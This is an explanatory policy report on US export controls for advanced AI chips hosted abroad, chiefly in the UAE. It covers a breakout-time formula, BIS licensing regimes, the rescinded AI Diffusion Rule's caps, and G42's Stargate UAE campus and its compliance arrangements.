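# Hosting advanced AI chips in other countries under security conditions

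## What hosting AI chips abroad means, and what breakout time measures

A country hosts AI chips when the chips are on its territory but another state's law still governs where they may go and who may use them. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running large AI models; Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known kind. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that in December 2026 Khazna Data Centers, a company of the Emirati technology group G42, finished two buildings in Abu Dhabi that are to supply a first 200 megawatts of computing capacity, and that the site entered commissioning. A US-designed chip in one of these buildings would be on Emirati soil, in a hall run by Khazna, while an AI company on another continent could send it work over a network.

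The United Arab Emirates is the host, the country where the chip is located. The United States is the supplier, the country whose export law governs the chip. Nvidia and the other firms that sell the hardware are the chip sellers, which we distinguish from the supplier because a firm's commercial terms can differ from a government's export terms. Khazna is the operator, the company that runs the data centre. The tenant is the company that sends in work and uses the chip without owning it. These parties have different kinds of control. The host has police and soldiers, the operator has the keys and administrator passwords, the tenant has its models and data, and the supplier has its export law and control over future shipments.

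The US government wants these arrangements to spread American technology around the world while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten US security, and these two aims are in tension. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, named both when it announced a new rule in November (BIS, 2026). Every chip sent abroad serves the first aim, but whether it harms the second depends largely on how fast somebody could put it to a forbidden use and how soon anyone else would know.

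### Why the supplier can set terms

US export rules still apply after a chip is sold. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines their scope, covers all US-origin items "wherever located". If an owner in Abu Dhabi ships a chip to a third country, BIS counts that as a reexport, and the rules can also apply to a transfer between companies inside the UAE.

Factories in Taiwan make many of the chips that Nvidia designs, so rules based only on a chip's origin would leave a large gap. US law therefore also covers a foreign-made chip if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. For advanced computing chips, this applies whatever the destination. Whether a shipment of covered chips needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user, under other parts of the regulations.

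Since 19 November 2026, the rules have also covered remote access, the use of chips over a network by someone in another place. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

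These conditions would carry little weight if the host could easily buy chips elsewhere, since US officials can't walk into a data center in Abu Dhabi and shut the chips down. But very few firms can make such chips, and some of the machines needed to make them come from a single supplier. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company that is the world's only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. ASML builds about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and itself depends on one German firm, Carl Zeiss, for the optics. A host that breaks its terms therefore risks losing access to spare parts, replacements and the next generation of chips. This leverage applies only to future deliveries, and chips already installed will keep running unless someone has built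 in a technical means of stopping them.

### Breakout time, from uranium to AI

The idea of breakout time comes from nuclear arms control. It is the time a state would need to build a bomb after deciding to, though analysts usually count only until it has enough weapons-grade uranium for one. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more. It let Iran keep enriching uranium, within limits meant to give others time to notice and act if Iran tried to build a bomb.

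For AI, breakout time is how long a party would need to get a prohibited AI capability after deciding to break a limit. *AI breakout time* would set the limit itself by this measure, rather than by which models are harmless. It proposes that the permitted level should be one from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach danger, defined as AI that can improve itself without human help or AI that enables biological attacks. The margin is deliberate because the author would rather aim for three years and turn out to have one than aim for one and turn out to have four months.

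The same essay describes where the comparison with uranium fails. Having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up enrichment of the other half, but partial progress in AI does speed up the rest, because current models already help researchers build their successors. Iran also had no bomb when it signed, whereas a large and poorly monitored stock of AI chips already exists. Another difference would make AI easier to control. A handful of companies hold the weights of the most capable models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Deleting those weights would push everyone's starting point back, though no further than the best model whose weights are already public.

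Another difference with hosting is that low-enriched uranium needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon, while a hosted chip is ready to use. With different software, a chip running a model for customers this week could be training a model next week.

For a party that must get hold of chips and then train a model on them, breakout time T has three parts:

T = t(access) + t(setup) + C / (N × r × u)

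The first part, t(access), is the time it takes to gain control of the chips. Soldiers could occupy a building in hours but then spend much longer getting past encrypted storage and locked accounts, perhaps without the staff who knew the system. A tenant who is already logged in needs almost no time.

The next term, t(setup), is the time needed to make the chips work together on the forbidden job, with power, cooling, network links, data and people in place. If the chips stay where they are, much of that already exists. If someone carries them off, the chips need a new site. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI to give an idea of how long building one takes: around 4 months for the fastest frontier data centre built so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one. Building in secret would probably take longer.

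The last part is the time spent computing. C is the number of arithmetic operations the job requires, N is the number of usable chips, r is one chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u is the share of that peak it achieves in practice. Multiplying N, r and u gives the actual speed of the whole machine, and dividing C by that speed gives the computing time in seconds. Dividing by 86,400 converts it to days.

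C is the most uncertain number in the formula. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that better algorithms will keep reducing the computation needed for dangerous training runs, and that much of the danger will come from training finished models further or simply running them. Someone who steals a model's weights might need only a small fraction of the original C, or none of it.

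N counts only chips that can work on the same job. In September 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the UAE was replacing its single large campus with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites. If so, the country could hold the same number of chips but have fewer available for one training run, or run them less efficiently. u is always below one because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other, and people who had just seized an unfamiliar system would likely achieve a lower u than the engineers who built it.

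Doubling N halves the computing time but does not change the time needed for access and setup. With enough chips, computing time approaches zero and T is almost entirely access and setup time. At a very large site, locks and staff loyalty could therefore matter more than another ten thousand chips. The formula also assumes that the party already knows how to train such a model; otherwise, T must include the time to learn or to hire people who know how.

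### Counting chips of different kinds

Chips differ in speed, so their number alone is a poor measure of computing power. US law measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the October 2023 controls used three criteria to identify controlled chips: TPP, performance density, and whether the seller designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

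Multiplying by bit length puts work at different precisions on one scale. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* lists the Nvidia H200 at a TPP of 15,840, which corresponds to 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Dividing the TPP by the bit length that the training run uses gives r for the formula. The regulation, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, also requires licence applicants to state the total TPP of each item they want to export, so BIS should be able to estimate N times r for every shipment it has licensed.

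Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that the H100 has the same processing performance as the H200, so its TPP is also 15,840. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese chip of 2025, has a TPP of 12,032, or 0.76 times that of the H100, so 100,000 of the Huawei chips are worth about 76,000 H100-equivalents.

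That figure reflects the chips' performance on paper. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C performs only 60 percent as well as an H100, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. On that basis, the same 100,000 chips come to 60,000 H100-equivalents. Both conversions are legitimate, but they measure different things, and lowering u to account for the shortfall already included in the 60 percent figure would count it twice.

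### Detection, response and the margin between them

A limit protects others only if breakout time exceeds detection time plus response time. Detection time runs from the first breach until others learn of it, and response time runs from then until they have responded effectively. The distinction dates back to at least 1989, when a US government assessment of the START nuclear treaty treated gathering information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready as separate problems (cited in Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*).

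Breakout time starts with a decision, while detection time starts with a breach, which may come later. A government could spend three months recruiting engineers and collecting training data without breaking any rule. Those months lengthen its breakout time but give nobody else any warning, so a careful analyst subtracts them from breakout time before comparing it with detection time.

Breakout time also changes from year to year. Gan, an economist, models a pause in AI development between a leading and a following country, in which the follower might secretly continue. Detection and response together must take less time than the follower needs to catch up, unless the pause is due to end sooner. In the model, computing power doubles every six months even while both sides comply, so the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and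 5.7 months after two. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later, detection meets a one-year standard set at the start but comes too late, because the follower needed only 8.6 months. Gan presents these numbers as illustrative, and catching up with a paused rival differs somewhat from reaching a prohibited capability, but the same mechanism applies to hosting because each new delivery raises N.

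Deterrence can work with a less strict test. In Gan's baseline, which uses assumed values for what each country stands to gain, a 32 percent chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Anyone who needs protection against an actual attempt, rather than just good odds that nobody will try, has to apply the stricter test.

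Hosting makes one part of detection easier because the supplier knows where the site is. Hidden sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a secret facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal but does not rule one out, and it leaves on the order of a million chips worldwide unaccounted for. At a declared site, the main uncertainties are what the chips are doing and whether all of them are still there.

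### Whose breakout

"Does hosting shorten breakout time?" has no single answer, because at least three clocks are running.

Breakout time for the host country applies when its government seizes the chips. The government already has the buildings and power, so setup may be quick, and most of the delay comes from gaining working control of the chips and running the computation. N is the number of chips in the country.

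The supplier's breakout time is how long the United States would need to exceed a limit it had accepted. It can access chips at home almost immediately. Chips in the Gulf are out of its physical reach, but if American companies can still use them over a network, moving them abroad may have barely slowed the United States.

A rival's breakout time applies to a third country, in practice usually China, that gains the use of hosted chips. It might rent them through a front company, and then it would not need a building for them. It might also obtain them by diversion, which is the physical transfer of chips to a person or place that the export terms forbid, and then it would have to house and power them. Stealing model weights would be a third way, and would also reduce C.

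A single shipment can shorten one country's breakout time and lengthen another's. Sending a thousand chips from Texas to Abu Dhabi increases the number the host could seize and may reduce the number the supplier could use at short notice. The effect on a rival depends almost entirely on who checks the data center's tenants and racks.

All three clocks measure the time needed to reach something prohibited, but no treaty currently prohibits it. Export terms forbid certain transfers and certain users, but they don't limit the AI that the host, the supplier or a rival may build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft of what such a treaty might contain, proposes starting with confidence-building and transparency measures because the political will for the full agreement does not exist. Any breakout estimate therefore has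 to state which hypothetical limit it assumes. A cap on the computation in one training run, a cap on the chips one party may hold and a ban on a particular capability would each give a different C in the formula, and the same building in Abu Dhabi could pass under one limit and fail under another.

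## Deciding which countries may host: licences, caps and location shares

The number of chips a host could seize depends on decisions the supplier makes before the chips leave the factory. The United States can judge each sale separately, or approve a data centre once and let it order what it needs. It can cap the computing power of a whole country, or limit what share of its chips a firm may put abroad. It can also publish a list of recipients who need no licence. BIS has written all five kinds of rule since 2023, but it has dropped the national cap and the location shares.

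### A licence for each sale

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to three groups of countries, which its regulations call D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, and Group D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were in D:4 at the time, so chip exports to them came to require licences because of a list made for missile technology. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the added countries simply as "other destinations of concern".

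The controls apply to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The H100 has a TPP of 15,840, more than three times the main threshold. Under the October 2023 rules, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country needs a licence wherever it takes delivery, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Paris.

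Licensing each sale lets officials see the buyer, the site and the quantity before anything ships, and attach conditions to their approval. But officials who review one order at a time may never have to decide how many chips the country should hold in total. Ten reasonable orders of 10,000 chips can add up to a 100,000-chip site that the same official might have refused. Buyers also complain that when they plan a data centre three years ahead, they can't know whether they will get the licences to fill it.

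### Approving a data centre in advance

BIS addressed the buyers' problem in October 2024 with the Data Center Validated End User programme, set out in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An operator that passed one thorough review could then receive controlled chips and most other equipment it needed without a licence for each shipment. The programme was open to data centres in countries where these chips required a licence, except those in group D:5.

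An applicant had to describe the physical security of every site that would hold the chips, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to the machines. It had to submit a cybersecurity plan in line with the standards of NIST, the US standards institute, along with plans for logging activity, vetting staff and reporting incidents. A cloud provider also had to explain how it managed its tenants' identities and access. In a separate document, the applicant had to estimate how much computing each intended use would require. Inspectors could later compare these estimates with actual use and investigate large differences, such as a customer's chatbot occupying 20,000 chips when it needs only 2,000.

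BIS asked applicants to list their current and potential customers, unless the law forbade them to share this, and to describe any dealings with organisations on US sanctions and restricted-party lists. Applicants also had to show how they would keep prohibited vendors out of their supply chains. They had to accept on-site reviews by US officials, who would check for missing chips and misuse of the computing power.

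The company's government also had to engage the US Commerce and State Departments and give assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then reviewed the application, and BIS issued a letter with conditions specific to the case. These could include a promise not to supply computing power above a set threshold to entities or countries of concern. Twice a year the company had to report the data centre's inventory, its customers and what the chips were used for. It could move chips within the country only to another of its own authorised sites.

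The condition on customers mattered because the export rules did not otherwise cover them. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Validation gave the agency a way to control these customers by agreement. Its main weakness is that most of the evidence comes from the applicant, so much depends on how often inspectors visit and what they can see. The programme also did not set how many chips a country should have, so any limit on quantity had to come from the individual letter.

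### The AI Diffusion Rule's caps

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination, the buyer and the amount.

Countries fell into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 others: ten EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland), the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose these 18 because their governments had measures against diversion and their firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. Companies from top-tier countries could generally buy chips for use there without a licence once they certified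 that they would follow certain terms. The bottom tier was Macau and the D:5 countries, and BIS continued to presume that it would refuse licences for them. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier.

Buyers in middle-tier countries needed no licence for small orders. For larger ones, BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap, and after that it would refuse. If the country's government gave suitable security assurances, BIS could raise the cap by up to 100 percent. A company could also apply to become a National Validated End User, which gave it its own allowance in each country where it operated.

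BIS set these quantities in TPP. Dividing by the H100's 15,840 gives the approximate number of H100-equivalents.

| Allowance in a middle-tier country | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap on licensed chips, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap, doubled after government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
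| One nationally validated company, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, last quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company, last quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The converted figures are so close to round numbers that the drafters probably started from a count of H100s. Every limit except the one for small orders applied to the total chips in place at a given time, so a chip that broke down or left the country made room for another.

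The country cap stayed flat for three years while a validated company's allowance grew eightfold. This was a strong incentive to accept validation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it intended the caps to have this effect. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS explained that a company's chips would count against the host country's cap while it bought under licences, but would stop counting once it was validated. The security requirements included FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed authorisation.

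The "national cap" was therefore much looser than its name suggests, since it limited only the chips that companies without validation could hold. Each validated company had its own allowance in a country, so five of them could have had 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by 2027. The real limit on a host's total was the number of companies that BIS was willing to validate.

### What the caps meant in time

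The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended each company allowance to permit a cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. This implies that BIS expected a frontier cluster at the end of 2025 to be roughly the size of the allowance for the end of 2026, which is 2.7 times the allowance for the end of 2025. By the formula for breakout time, a training run that took three months on the frontier cluster would take about eight months on the permitted one, at equal efficiency, so a cluster a year behind in size could finish a given run only five months later.

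Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the size at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control the export of a model's weights. A government using all the chips allowed under the country cap could complete a run of that size in about 59 days. This assumes that the chips, totalling 790 million TPP, achieve 40 percent of their peak speed of about 4.9 × 10^19 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The government would first have to take the chips from their various owners and connect them, which could easily take longer than the computation. The dispersal of the chips would therefore have protected others from a quick breakout more than the cap itself.

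### Limits on where a firm could put its chips

Cloud companies from the top tier could apply to become Universal Validated End Users. This status let them build data centres almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries under a single authorisation, after giving BIS 180 days' notice of each new site. In return, they could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power, again measured in TPP, outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. Companies headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of their computing power there.

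A US company with a million H100-equivalents could put 250,000 of them in countries outside the top tier, but no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries, such as the UAE. So it would need at least four host countries to place all 250,000. At least 500,000 would have to stay in the United States.

The stated concerns were diversion and misuse, but the 7 percent limit in effect also capped what a host could seize from any of these companies. If every such company put the full 7 percent in the same country and its government took everything, the companies together would still have 93 percent, or about 13 times as much computing power as the government. With the same kind of chips and equal efficiency, a training run would take the government about 13 times as long as it would take the companies together.

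The comparison changes if the companies do not pool their chips. If ten firms of equal size each put 7 percent of their chips in Abu Dhabi, the host would have three-quarters as much computing power as any one firm had left elsewhere. A limit on each firm's share therefore keeps the host well behind the industry as a whole, but not necessarily far behind the leading firm. The number of chips the limit allows also rises as the firms' fleets grow.

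The 7 percent limit also missed rented chips, because BIS counted only the computing power that a firm and its parents and subsidiaries owned. If a US company had rented chips from an Emirati owner instead of importing its own, they would have counted towards the owner's allowance, not the US company's 7 percent. This would make little difference to a host considering seizure, because the chips would be in the same place either way.

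The requirement to keep half at home affects the supplier's own breakout time. It guaranteed that the US government could always physically reach at least half of the computing power of each US company with this status. This is a sensible way to slow a rival or a host, but it would not reassure a country worried about what the United States might build.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

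The drafters thought every export of advanced chips carries some risk of theft or diversion, even to a trustworthy buyer in an allied country. They cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in a range of countries that the controls didn't cover. If BIS requires licences only for some countries, such buyers can move to others, and a worldwide requirement would prevent this. The drafters also wanted the largest clusters and the most advanced models to spread in stages, so that governments could learn what each generation could do before it was available everywhere. They argued that other countries would lose little, because the rule placed no new restrictions on using American models over a network.

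They did not want to stop exports altogether. They thought the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless trustworthy foreign buyers had large quantities of chips, and that US developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead. The published three-year schedule was supposed to let both groups plan.

Industry and partner governments still protested. Nvidia said on the day of the announcement that the rule threatened innovation and economic growth worldwide. The European Commission objected that it restricted sales to some EU members and their companies. Only ten of the EU's 27 countries were in the top tier, while Poland, Portugal and Austria were in the same tier as the UAE. A company with chips in both Warsaw and Berlin would have had to count only the Warsaw chips against a limit.

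This is a good objection to the tiers. Two criteria and three categories are a crude way to sort nearly 200 countries. A government in the middle tier could ask only for a doubled cap, because the rule offered no procedure for moving up. The broader claim that the rule would severely restrict American sales is harder to assess. A company with validated status could have installed far more chips than most countries had, but the application was demanding and nobody knows how quickly BIS would have processed it.

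### From caps to export promotion

In May 2025, in the week most of the obligations were due to begin, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and had harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

The Trump administration then shifted towards promoting exports. In July 2025 the president signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data-centre systems, models and applications for foreign customers. Federal agencies would support the chosen packages with financing and diplomacy. A promotion programme aims to encourage large orders, such as one from Abu Dhabi that would have used up an allowance under the AI Diffusion Rule.

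The old rule remained in the regulations for another year and a half. According to Morrison Foerster, this left companies unsure whether the parts that restated earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) were still valid. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that the agency had never enforced it. The rescission removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps and the location shares. BIS kept the worldwide reach of US law over foreign-made advanced chips and an exception for shipments to factories and warehouses, and returned to licensing by country group.

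In the same document, which deals mainly with remote access, BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. It had gone back to adding countries one at a time, after the risk in each had become apparent. The problem with this approach was probably already familiar when the AI Diffusion Rule was drafted.

Saudi buyers get licences case by case, while a rule of July 2026 lets approved entities in the UAE, which are named companies and agencies, receive advanced chips without one. Such a list is quick and predictable for chip sellers, who only have to check a name and its terms. The government that keeps the list must vet each entity before adding it, and must then notice if its owners, customers or loyalties change. A list alone also does not limit the number of chips, so two hosts with equally short lists could end up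 with very different stocks.

The table compares the five routes. Withdrawing permission here means stopping future deliveries.

| Route | Who bears the burden of proof | How fast the supplier can withdraw permission | What quantity it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for each sale | The exporter, for every order, unless BIS presumes approval | Fast: BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice | The chips in one order |
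| Validated data centre | The applicant, with assurances from its government | Fairly fast: officials can act against one company | Whatever the letter specifies; under the 2025 rule, each company's chips in one country |
| National cap | BIS below the cap, where it presumes approval; above it, BIS refuses | Slow: BIS must amend a regulation | Licensed chips in one country, excluding those of validated companies |
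| Location share | The company, which must track where its chips are | Slow: the company must move chips or add more elsewhere | The proportion of a company's own chips in one country or region |
| List of approved recipients | The supplier, before it adds a name | Moderate: BIS must amend the list | Nothing, unless the list comes with a limit |

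## The United Arab Emirates: who owns, runs and uses the chips

Most of the companies on BIS's list of approved recipients in the UAE are American. The main Emirati one is G42, which builds data centres and sells computing power. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. G42 and the government are legally separate, but Sheikh Tahnoon has great influence over both, so G42 cannot be relied on to resist a government order.

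### Microsoft and the break with China

G42 used to invest in China. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*, a US lawmaker urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on the company because of its ties to Beijing. G42 replied that since 2022 it had aimed to align with its US partners and not to deal with Chinese companies. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it had already divested all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a physical presence in China.

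Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. According to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 had by then removed its equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and moved work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said that a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments, the first of its kind, backed the deal. Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology.

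This arrangement made a private company the inspector. Microsoft can probably see more of G42's daily work than an official who visits once a year, because some of that work runs on Microsoft's own cloud. But Microsoft also owns part of G42 and is expanding in the country. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) puts Microsoft's total commitment to the UAE at $15.2 billion, including 200 megawatts of new data-centre capacity built through G42's subsidiary Khazna. Microsoft would lose money if reporting a breach stopped the supply of chips. Its audits are therefore more likely to catch careless or dishonest employees than a breach ordered by G42's leadership.

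The evidence that G42 has broken with China comes mostly from people with a stake in the answer. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had severed its Chinese ties. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) still mentions reported ties to Huawei as a possible reason for the State Department's caution about the chip sales. An auditor can check for Huawei equipment by inspecting the racks, but continuing personal or commercial relationships are much harder to check for.

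### The May 2025 framework and Stargate UAE

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Its centrepiece was a ten-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which G42 would build and US companies would help operate. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power was reserved for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers". The two governments also promised to tighten checks on who the customers are.

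Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, put the American role more strongly, saying in WAM's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that American companies would operate the data centres and offer "American-managed cloud services" across the region. The UAE committed to matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States and reaffirmed this in July 2026, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

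Stargate UAE is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster within the campus. The two buildings that Khazna finished in December 2026 are its first 200 megawatts. G42 pays for the buildings, while OpenAI and the US cloud company Oracle were to operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

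If these descriptions are right, two groups share the operator's job. Khazna presumably looks after the building, including its doors, power and cooling, while OpenAI and Oracle run the machines. This division would lengthen t(access) in a seizure, unless G42's engineers also held the administrator accounts. It isn't clear from the public descriptions which staff hold which passwords.

The tenants for the rest of the campus are less certain. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) reported that in September 2025 G42 was negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI but had not signed any of them. G42 was also looking for chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. All three are American, so buying from them would make G42 less dependent on Nvidia, but the chips would still be subject to US export law.

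The reported plan to disperse the campus after Iranian attacks could bring in military users. Stan relays that one option under discussion was to put the most sensitive military computing inside mountains, though Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. The 2025 announcement was about cloud services for customers across the region, so military use on this scale would be a considerable addition.

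### Chips promised, licensed, delivered and installed

The best-known figure for the UAE, 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, comes from press reports. PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that talks began at 100,000 chips a year and ended at 500,000 a year until 2027. A fifth of these would go to G42 and much of the rest to American companies' operations in the region.

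The first licences, issued in October 2025, covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to Reuters' *US allows Nvidia to resume some chip sales to UAE, report says* (2025), which gave no chip count. Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact* (2025) noted that G42 was not among the recipients. In November, the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi company.

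Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to supply 253,000 H100-equivalents, or about 126,500 per 100 megawatts. Dividing this by 35,000 gives roughly 3.6 H100-equivalents per chip. Both inputs are approximate, so the conversions below are only suitable for comparing orders of magnitude.

| Quantity | Chips | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
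|---|---|---|
| Reported quota for the UAE, per year | 500,000 | 1.8 million |
| Reported share for G42, per year | 100,000 | 360,000 |
| Licensed in October 2025, excluding G42 | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Licensed for G42 in November 2025 | 35,000 | 126,000 |
| Delivered in May 2026 | "First batch", not disclosed | Unknown |
| Installed at Stargate UAE, November 2026 | None, by Epoch AI's estimate | 0 |
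| Planned for the first 200 megawatts | About 70,000 | 253,000 |
| Planned for the full gigawatt, early 2028 | About 560,000 | 2.02 million |

One year of G42's reported share would exceed the 320,000 H100-equivalents that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a validated company hold in the UAE by 2027. Even the 35,000 licensed chips come to about two and a half times the rule's country cap.

The licence was nevertheless too small for the first phase of Stargate. Peng Xiao said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online, but by this estimate 35,000 chips would use only half of that. G42 might have expected more licences, or chips that Oracle would import under its own licence. Since July 2026, G42 has not needed a licence.

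The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the "first batch" of chips arrived in May, citing an announcement at a Washington think tank. *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (2026), by Almheiri, the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, confirmed the month. Neither source gave a count. Almheiri also wrote that the campus would bring its first 500 megawatts online in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the two finished buildings, which will supply 200 megawatts. Even those buildings are late by one official timetable. The head of the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala had promised them for the third quarter, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

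Epoch AI's estimate of zero installed chips, updated on 18 November 2026, relies partly on satellite images that were then a year old. Still, the halls were probably not ready in May, so the first batch most likely went to another Emirati data centre or into storage. Outsiders can't tell which, but the US government should know because it attached reporting requirements to the licences.

### G42's compliance system

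G42 has built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment to hold the chips. The Commerce Department approved this framework, according to The Standard's *Washington bets on UAE as its advanced AI outpost*. After a meeting of the US and UAE governments in March 2026, the State Department described it as already operational. The framework covers site and network security and controls against diversion, but its detailed specification is not public.

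A second element is meant to let the US government see how G42's clusters are used. The National (2026) reported that in February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a stronger assurance framework for the export, deployment and care of American chips. Helberg told Congress the same month that the company had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a military term for a display that several parties share. He said it would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using the clusters in ways that broke US export rules. He called it unprecedented and suggested that other members of Pax Silica, a US-led technology coalition that the UAE joined in January 2026, might adopt it.

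It is unclear how much of this exists. In April, a State Department statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) said G42 and its US partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. In July, Almheiri wrote that it "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility" of the chips. G42 may have finished the system in those three months, or Almheiri may have been describing what it is meant to do.

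If G42's own software supplies the display's data, the display's value to an inspector also depends on whether the company could alter the data without anyone noticing. If it couldn't, US officials could learn of an unauthorised user in hours instead of at the next inspection.

### The rule of July 2026

BIS changed the terms with a rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register), which took effect on 10 July 2026. The rule removed the UAE from country groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology) and added it to A:5, which consists mostly of NATO members and other close allies. Freifeld (2026) pointed out in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only A:5 member outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their rules on sensitive goods.

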